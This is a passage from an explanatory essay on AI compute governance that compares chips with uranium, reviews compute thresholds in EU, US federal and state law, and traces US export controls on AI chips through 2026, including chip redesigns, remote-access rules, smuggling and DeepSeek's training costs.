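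The biggest difference between chips and uranium is that chips have so many harmless uses. Uranium has civilian uses too, but its enrichment level is a good indication of its purpose. Most nuclear power stations use fuel enriched to around 3–5%, while weapons generally need about 90%. Nothing comparable distinguishes a dangerous chip, because the same H100 can be used to answer questions about cooking, help design a medicine or train a model that somebody will misuse. Even a group of 32,000 H100s probably belongs to an ordinary business. Governments therefore have to find out what people are doing with their chips, or accept that a restriction will mostly affect people who meant no harm.

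Chips are also harder to track than uranium because they are not radioactive. Detectors at ports cannot pick them up, and much of nuclear inspection depends on matching radiation to the exact composition of a material. Trained models can also spread in a way that enriched uranium can't. A group that obtains a model's weights can skip the training run, the one step that required huge amounts of compute, whereas a group that obtains the design of a nuclear bomb still has to find the material. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to this, and take it as a reason to set up controls before the weights of dangerous models become widely available.

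The comparison can still be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use the comparison, found that their purposes often do not depend on the two technologies being alike. For example, a government could copy nuclear inspectors' use of serial numbers and tamper-proof seals because those methods suit any valuable object that owners might try to divert.

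### Privacy and the concentration of power

Sastry and colleagues disagreed about which uses of compute governance would be desirable, and a long section of their paper covers the damage it could do. People now use computers to bank, write, argue about politics and look after their health, so monitoring what computers do can reveal almost anything about them. Mandatory reporting could also expose companies' secrets. If a report of how much compute a developer used for a model leaked, competitors would learn roughly what it would take to match that model.

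Some checks need very little private information. Heim and colleagues note that a cloud company already knows how many chips a customer rents, when the customer uses them, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. A cluster serving a chatbot constantly exchanges data over the internet, while a cluster training a model mostly reads data stored on the premises. The cloud company can therefore often guess whether a customer is training a model or serving one without looking at the customer's data. The guess is less reliable if the customer wants to hide what it is doing, because it could generate false traffic.

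The danger from concentrated power is harder to reduce, because an authority that can deny compute to a reckless developer can also deny it to a political opponent. Companies might try to influence the regulator to hold back their competitors, and officials might use its power for their own purposes. Sastry and colleagues discuss a proposal to share control of the largest training runs among several parties, each with a veto. This would stop any one party from acting alone, but it would also let any of them block useful work.

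A shortage of compute weakens outsiders even without regulation. Brundage and colleagues worried that university researchers had too little of it to check companies' claims about their systems, and recommended that governments pay for more. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which favors communities running AI systems collectively, counts the compute bottleneck among the main obstacles. A licensing scheme that only large companies could afford to comply with would weaken both groups further.

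To limit these risks, Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their rules at least once a year and that people affected by a decision be able to challenge it in court. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing entirely. By their estimate, renting enough compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs at least $100 million, far more than any ordinary consumer, university laboratory or start-up could afford. But this exemption works only while dangerous work needs that much compute. If people learned to train dangerous models on large numbers of linked gaming cards, which Sastry and colleagues think is possible in principle, governments might have to rely more on other tools.

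## Compute thresholds in law

A law that exempts small-scale computing needs a cutoff, and legislators in Europe and the United States have used compute thresholds to set one. Once a model's training compute passes a set number of FLOP, its developer has certain duties to the authorities or the public.

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer estimates that a planned model will exceed this, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm to society, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. According to Heim and Koessler, the developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The developer can argue that the model is harmless despite its size, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

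A compute threshold improves safety only through the duties it triggers. Testing can reveal that a model is good at breaking into computers, and better security makes its weights harder to steal. Officials learn from incident reports about failures that a company might prefer to keep quiet. These benefits depend on developers reporting their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators have relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

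Goertzel and Pitt looked for a line between AGI research and ordinary software, and found none clear enough to write into policy. A compute threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Nobody has to decide how general a call-centre chatbot or a cleaning robot is if its training took far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But Goertzel and Pitt were considering a ban, whereas crossing the compute threshold mostly brings tests and paperwork, so legislators can accept a cruder criterion. Legislators have shown that a government can draw a clear line, but they still cannot use training compute to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

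### From the executive order to the state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to tell the government about planned or ongoing training, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required reports on computing clusters that had fast enough networking and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

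California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Critics objected to the bill's duties more than its threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists their main complaints: that the bill would create new liability for harms caused by AI, make developers build in a way to shut their models down, and require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill in September 2024, did criticise the threshold. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

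Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. The legislature based SB 53 on this approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law still applies only above 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't cover the smaller models he had worried about, and its duties are much lighter than those in SB 1047. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains that the largest developers must write a safety framework covering, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, how they secure unreleased weights, and how they respond to critical incidents.

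New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which used cost as well as compute to determine which models it covered. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a version that covered models costing about $100 million to train and some smaller ones costing at least $5 million. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law. The table compares the Act with the other measures.

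| Measure | Threshold | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for mainly biological data) | Report planned training, security measures and red-team results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, maintain security | Duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
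| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and a cost above $100 million | Follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety information, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations, with a revenue test for large developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

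Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has passed nothing similar.

It is too early to say how much the Californian law has achieved. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Scott Singer and colleagues describe the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. They note that California still has to settle basic matters, including which companies the policy should cover and how officials should sort through the incident reports.

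### What counts towards the total

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly four times the EU threshold but 38% of the American one. European regulators can therefore presume that it poses a systemic risk, but it does not count as a frontier model under Californian law. Meta released it before the European duties began, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds both thresholds.

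Small counting errors make no difference to either model. They would matter for a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because its developer could have avoided the European duties by leaving some computation out of the count. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers estimate computation from the chips they used and the running time, or from the model's design and the amount of data, as long as they believe the estimate is within 30% of the true figure.

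Experts disagree more about which computations to include. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that the scaling laws that justify a threshold relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually added little compute. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was 14% of pre-training compute. They also thought a wider count would be impractical, because many companies fine-tune the same model, often repeatedly, and each would have to measure its compute again.

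Legislators still chose to count more than pre-training compute. The AI Act's explanatory text includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples produced by another model). According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. The wider count now looks like the better choice, because developers could stay below a narrower threshold by moving compute from pre-training to later stages. Heim and Koessler themselves noted that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

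Thousands of people adapt models that somebody else has trained. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take roughly 4,000 H100s 90 days. Ordinary fine-tuning uses around 1% of the original compute, so a company that adapts Llama to answer questions about insurance takes on no new duties as its provider.

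California instead adds the compute used for further training to the compute used for the original model. A developer that began with Llama 3.1 405B would need another 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to cross the threshold, which would take about 20,000 H100s running for 90 days. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, so it can apply before a training run is finished.

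### How many models cross the line

When the executive order was in force, its threshold was higher than any released model had reached. The EU threshold was never as exclusive, as Epoch AI's count of 33 models by mid-2025 shows, and the number will rise quickly if compute continues to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast how many models would have crossed each line by the end of 2028:

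| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

The forecast also shows the number of models added growing each year. That would give regulators more work, and more of it would concern developers well behind the frontier. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips cost about $7 million for a 10²⁵ FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. They assumed a low rental price and left out staff and experiments, but a well-funded start-up could afford even a few times $7 million.

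David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. Sacks wrote in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The forecast supports his view that coverage would grow. How much harm this would do depends on the duties the bill imposes, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized the draft as much weaker than the leading bill then in Congress.

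One remedy, which Erben and colleagues propose in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. Heim and Koessler were less sure whether a threshold should go up or down. It might need to rise if regulators learn that models of a given size are fairly safe, or fall as better methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute.

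A threshold could also move automatically with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year up to 2028, which would keep the regulator's workload manageable. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it without having become any safer. A moving threshold therefore suits a law aimed at unfamiliar new abilities much better than a law against, say, help with biological weapons, because that ability stays dangerous even after larger models appear.

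The laws also differ in who can change the threshold. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, which does not need a full vote of the European Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025).

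### Whether compute predicts danger

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known criticism of these laws in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called thresholds as governments had implemented them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, and that people are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

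Her evidence includes small models that outperform larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had released seven months earlier. By the usual rule, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴, so the better model used roughly a fifth of the compute.

Hooker also pointed out that no model in use in mid-2024 met the executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. She took this to mean that governments were guarding against risks they imagined in future models and paying too little attention to harm from existing ones. Grok 4 and probably several other models have since passed the threshold. The objection was also weak because the rule was meant to take effect before a new kind of model reached the public. However, a compute threshold does nothing about a small model that is already causing harm.

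Heim and Koessler, who answered Hooker in a revised version of their paper, agreed with much of this. They describe a chain of three correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. Each of these correlations can fail. On some tasks, larger models have done worse, at least for a while. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or power companies can withstand an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

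Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter, like those regulators already use for contaminants and online platforms. The few models above the threshold then undergo tests and risk assessments, which should determine what precautions a developer has to take. They add that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. They think Hooker misunderstood how existing laws use thresholds. Under the AI Act, for example, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must investigate the model's risks, and the precautions depend on what the developer finds.

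This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because testing costs relatively little for a company that can spend $100 million on a training run. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the line never gets the more precise tests that are supposed to make up for the crude filter. Heim and Koessler reply that other laws still cover such models, including rules for particular uses of AI, criminal law and liability for damage. But those laws mostly take effect after harm has been done, and the case for thresholds rests on harms so large that acting afterwards is too late.

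The AI Act partly guards against this. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a model can also qualify on benchmarks and other indicators, so a small model trained to imitate a large one may still be covered. SB 53 has no such provision, because its drafters chose to exclude models below the compute threshold. Neither law's threshold counts the compute a model uses after release, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a serious threat to the whole approach.

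Some critics accept thresholds for modest purposes. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* regards the executive order as a plausible first draft, since the order's basic aim was to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to tell the government about their plans, but doubts that thresholds can support any rule that imposes real costs on developers. This is fairly close to Heim and Koessler's principle, although they would accept heavier duties once testing shows that a model is dangerous.

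### Testing abilities directly

If compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, a law could instead base its threshold on abilities, covering, for example, any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes these capability thresholds from compute thresholds and from risk thresholds, which set the highest acceptable likelihood of a given amount of harm. Ability is a better guide to danger than compute, though still an imperfect one. The paper argues that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

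However, if a law used an ability threshold as its first test, the threshold would come too late to trigger security measures during training, when someone might already steal the weights. Somebody would also have to test every model to find out which ones the law covers.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also warns that testers find only the dangers they think to look for. It therefore proposes compute thresholds at which developers would have to pause. This contradicts the advice in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and which approach is better depends on how much danger the tests miss. If they miss a lot, a crude limit may be justified even though it would prevent some useful models from being built. However, supporters of a pause cannot show that the limit is in the right place, because it is meant to guard against unknown dangers, and nobody can tell how much compute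 would produce them.

Most proposals combine compute thresholds with tests of a model's abilities. In comments on a draft of the California report, the Institute for Law & AI called compute an excellent initial filter and ability tests a particularly promising complement. It also suggested exemptions and several tiers of duties, so that a model just over the threshold would not face the same requirements as the largest ones.

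### Rules for companies instead of models

A legislature can also select developers by their revenue or spending and regulate all their AI work, whatever the size of any one model. Michigan's House Bill 4668 comes close to this approach. According to the Reason Foundation, it has no compute threshold and covers any organisation that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

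Much of what could go wrong at an AI company has little to do with any one training run. A threshold based on the final run leaves out the experiments that take up much of a developer's compute, and it is a poor guide to how well the company guards its offices or how it uses AI agents in its own research. A rule for the whole company can cover all of these, and it avoids arguments about which fine-tuning runs count towards which model.

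Revenue is a poor way to choose which companies to regulate. A supermarket chain can have high revenue without training frontier models, and a new laboratory may have billions of dollars from investors but no revenue. SB 53 avoids the first problem by applying its revenue test only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. Legislators originally set the figure at $100 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that New York uses revenue in the same way, whereas a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less.

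Spending on AI is a better measure, but it is closely related to compute because chips are the largest expense. The main difference is that as chips get cheaper, a compute threshold begins to cover smaller companies because they can afford more FLOP. A spending threshold continues to exempt these companies even as their models become more powerful. Legislatures should therefore prefer a spending threshold if they mainly want to protect start-ups, and a compute threshold if they mainly fear powerful models. Neither threshold covers a dangerous model built with little money and compute.

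### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, sets thresholds for both computing power and money. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three tiers. The lowest begins with models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The middle tier's thresholds are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI. The highest tier's are $5 billion and $10 billion, which would cover about five companies. According to the post, a test based on revenue alone had missed well-funded laboratories with nothing yet to sell.

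*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The bill uses compute and money to determine which developers must look for such risks.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and two other bills have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before developers could release advanced models, which Hashim and colleagues describe as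 putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.

Hashim and colleagues compare the bills by these powers and do not discuss where each sets its threshold. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), refers to "frontier labs" and "frontier models" without giving a figure in FLOP or dollars. The choice of threshold will matter more in these bills than it does in California. A developer whose model is covered by mistake has to publish some extra documents under SB 53, but under the MONITOR Act it could not release the model until it had approval. Heim and Koessler's principle would still allow a licensing law to use a compute threshold,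 but only to decide which models need a licence, with tests deciding which ones receive it.

The SAFE AI Act could go further than any of the threshold laws. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast the abilities of companies' models grow, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest input to measure, so officials could use this power to cap the size of training runs. Most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. Congress has not yet voted on any of the three bills.

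## Export controls on AI chips

Compute thresholds bind only developers within a legislature's jurisdiction. A Chinese company that does no business in California, for example, has no reason to publish a safety framework for the state's officials. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit what Chinese companies can build by restricting the chips they can buy.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes performance limits for chips and a list of destinations. Anyone sending a chip above the limits to one of those destinations needs a licence from the Bureau. For China, the Bureau has usually applied a presumption of denial, so most applicants can expect to be refused. TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, but the rules also cover foreign products made with American technology, including nearly every advanced AI chip.

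The United States also restricts the machines and expertise needed to make advanced chips, because restricting only chips would give Chinese manufacturers a protected market and a strong reason to supply it. A six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts, so the Bureau put the first controls into force almost at once. Japan and the Netherlands added their own equipment controls in 2023. Together, these controls came close to the joint restriction that Khan had considered in 2019.

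### Drawing the line, and designing chips to fit under it

In late August 2022, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), officials sent notices to Nvidia and AMD limiting their exports. A general rule followed on 7 October. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to satisfy this condition:

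trillions of operations per second × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. This put it just above the threshold for export controls.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that matched them in 16-bit arithmetic but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links can delay training because thousands of chips must constantly share results, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips wait less. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

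According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the October 2023 rule dropped the limit on link speed and renamed the other measure total processing performance (TPP). Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links. The Bureau also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. If a designer splits a chip with a TPP of 8,000 into two chips of 4,000, each falls below 4,800, but the density stays the same because the area has halved too. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one, much as buyers in the 1990s had linked ordinary computers to get round the limits on supercomputers.

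Nvidia's specifications give these results for five of its chips:

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 19.5 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 19.5 | No licence | Licence |
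| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the rules changed. A weaker data-centre chip still fell under the 2023 rule if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 narrowly avoids both conditions. It does about a seventh as much arithmetic as an H100, which makes it a poor chip for training, but it reads its memory faster. This makes it much more useful for inference than you would expect from its TPP, because the processor spends much of its time fetching weights from memory when a model answers questions.

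In December 2024 the Bureau extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory itself. It required licences for any that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area, a limit that all such memory in production exceeded. Chinese companies could design AI processors and have some of them made in China, but they still relied on foreign suppliers for this memory.

The 2023 rule exempts chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so the rule doesn't cover most gaming cards. Such a narrow rule leaves chip designers plenty of room to look for ways around it, and officials have had to revise it repeatedly.

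### Military and economic rivalry

In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, develop autonomous weapons, improve the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens without regard for their rights. The Bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the companion rule on equipment, also presents the controls as a way to restrict China's military modernisation.

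By October 2023, the Bureau was putting much more emphasis on frontier models in its reasoning. It warned that large models with civilian and military uses could help people design weapons of mass destruction, and that China could use them for targeting, battlefield planning and cyberattacks. It also cited a US law under which national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, so the motive was partly economic.

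Yudkowsky worried most about an AI that nobody could control, which would threaten people just as much if an American company built it. Export controls do not limit how many chips American companies can buy at home. They may even help those companies by leaving them more chips and weakening their competitors.

Scaling only partly explains the export controls on AI chips. The United States had restricted computer exports to its rivals long before anyone trained a large language model, and it might have kept advanced chips from China solely because they could help develop nuclear weapons. But scaling gave officials a much stronger reason to restrict AI chips in particular, and it influenced the technical limits they chose. They rewrote the 2022 rule because it had missed chips that were good at training AI.

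Early AI-risk writers such as McGinnis and Miller expected rivalry between countries to prevent regulation, but rivalry motivated these controls. Because one competitor imposed them on another, they do nothing to slow the competitor that is ahead.

### A worldwide rule, then sales to China

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licensing system to the whole world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes its three parts: wider controls on chips, new controls on model weights, and security requirements for places that store advanced chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting buyers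 access the large clusters needed for training if they accepted safety and security conditions.

The AI Diffusion Rule addressed the concerns of people who write about AI risk more directly than earlier export rules had. It would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, the same figure used in Biden's executive order. But companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

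The new administration changed its policy on sales to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to export the H20, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory.

A rule published in January 2026 set new limits, which Compute Law Blog puts at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials would consider direct exports of chips below both limits case by case and continue to refuse most others. The H200 qualifies for case-by-case review, with a TPP of about 15,840 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The newer B300 does not, because its speed on 16-bit numbers alone gives it a TPP of 36,000. The government was now willing to license the H200, which has more than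 six times the TPP of the H20, a chip it had once objected to.

The permission came with conditions, listed in the Federal Register (2026). A company could ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it had shipped to customers in the United States, and its sales could not divert factory capacity from American buyers. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and applicants had to name remote users from China and several other countries. These conditions protect American supply and make it harder for sellers to misdescribe a chip, but they do not stop a buyer from using the chips to train a frontier model.

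*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to use one in Malaysia over the internet. In October 2023, the Bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It responded to the purchases by requiring a licence to supply the chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates this requirement to November 2023. For rented chips, the Bureau only asked cloud companies for comments.

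A rule on the subject took three more years to produce and came into force on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule controls the chips a data centre receives rather than treating each hour of rented computing as an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later.

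Since one H100 has a TPP of 15,840, the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s.

At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold applies to each data centre, and operators must count linked data centres together, so a company could not avoid it by spreading one large cluster over several connected buildings. It could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unconnected operators, which would be enough to run models for customers but awkward for training a large one.

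Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or may face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which officials considered likely diversion routes, but it exempts many American-owned projects there. It formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Bureau's claims about whether earlier rental arrangements were legal could be challenged.

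*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, refers to "super intelligence" chips and servers. But it gives familiar reasons for the rule, namely national security and preventing foreign data centres from being a way round existing restrictions.

Congress may soon put much of this into law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures on chips to the annual defence bill, which Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described as a new escalation. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, gave it on 3 December. As of 5 December, the measures are not yet law:

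- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.
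- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

Writing the ban into law would make it harder for one administration to reverse another's policy, or its own, as happened repeatedly between 2023 and 2026.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled vary widely because the trade is hidden. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could complete four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each in 90 days. But the chips went to many buyers, and 10,000 H100s could not complete even one such run in that time.

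In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300, a restricted Blackwell product, and had used others in Thailand. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kratsios thought Moonshot had probably used them for training. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. In December, Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026), acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

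Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's leading chip was then roughly 80% as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so 200,000 would have equalled about 160,000 H100s. Soon afterwards the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents, of which 160,000 is around 1%. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but his figure is broadly consistent with Huawei's 3% share of the computing capacity that the five main suppliers shipped in late 2025.

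TSMC also supplied Huawei, without knowing who its real customer was. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported that companies acting for Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip. Huawei's leading chip uses two, so this was enough for about a million chips, five times Kessler's estimate for a year's production. The United States has since required chip factories to check more carefully who their customers are, and the November 2026 rule tightens those checks.

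### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a model called V3 in December 2024 and reported that its final training run had cost about $5.6 million. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. In its technical report, the company based the figure on 2.8 million hours of chip time on 2,048 H800s, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments.

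The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about a twelfth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed Llama on most tasks and was comparable to the leading closed models of the time.

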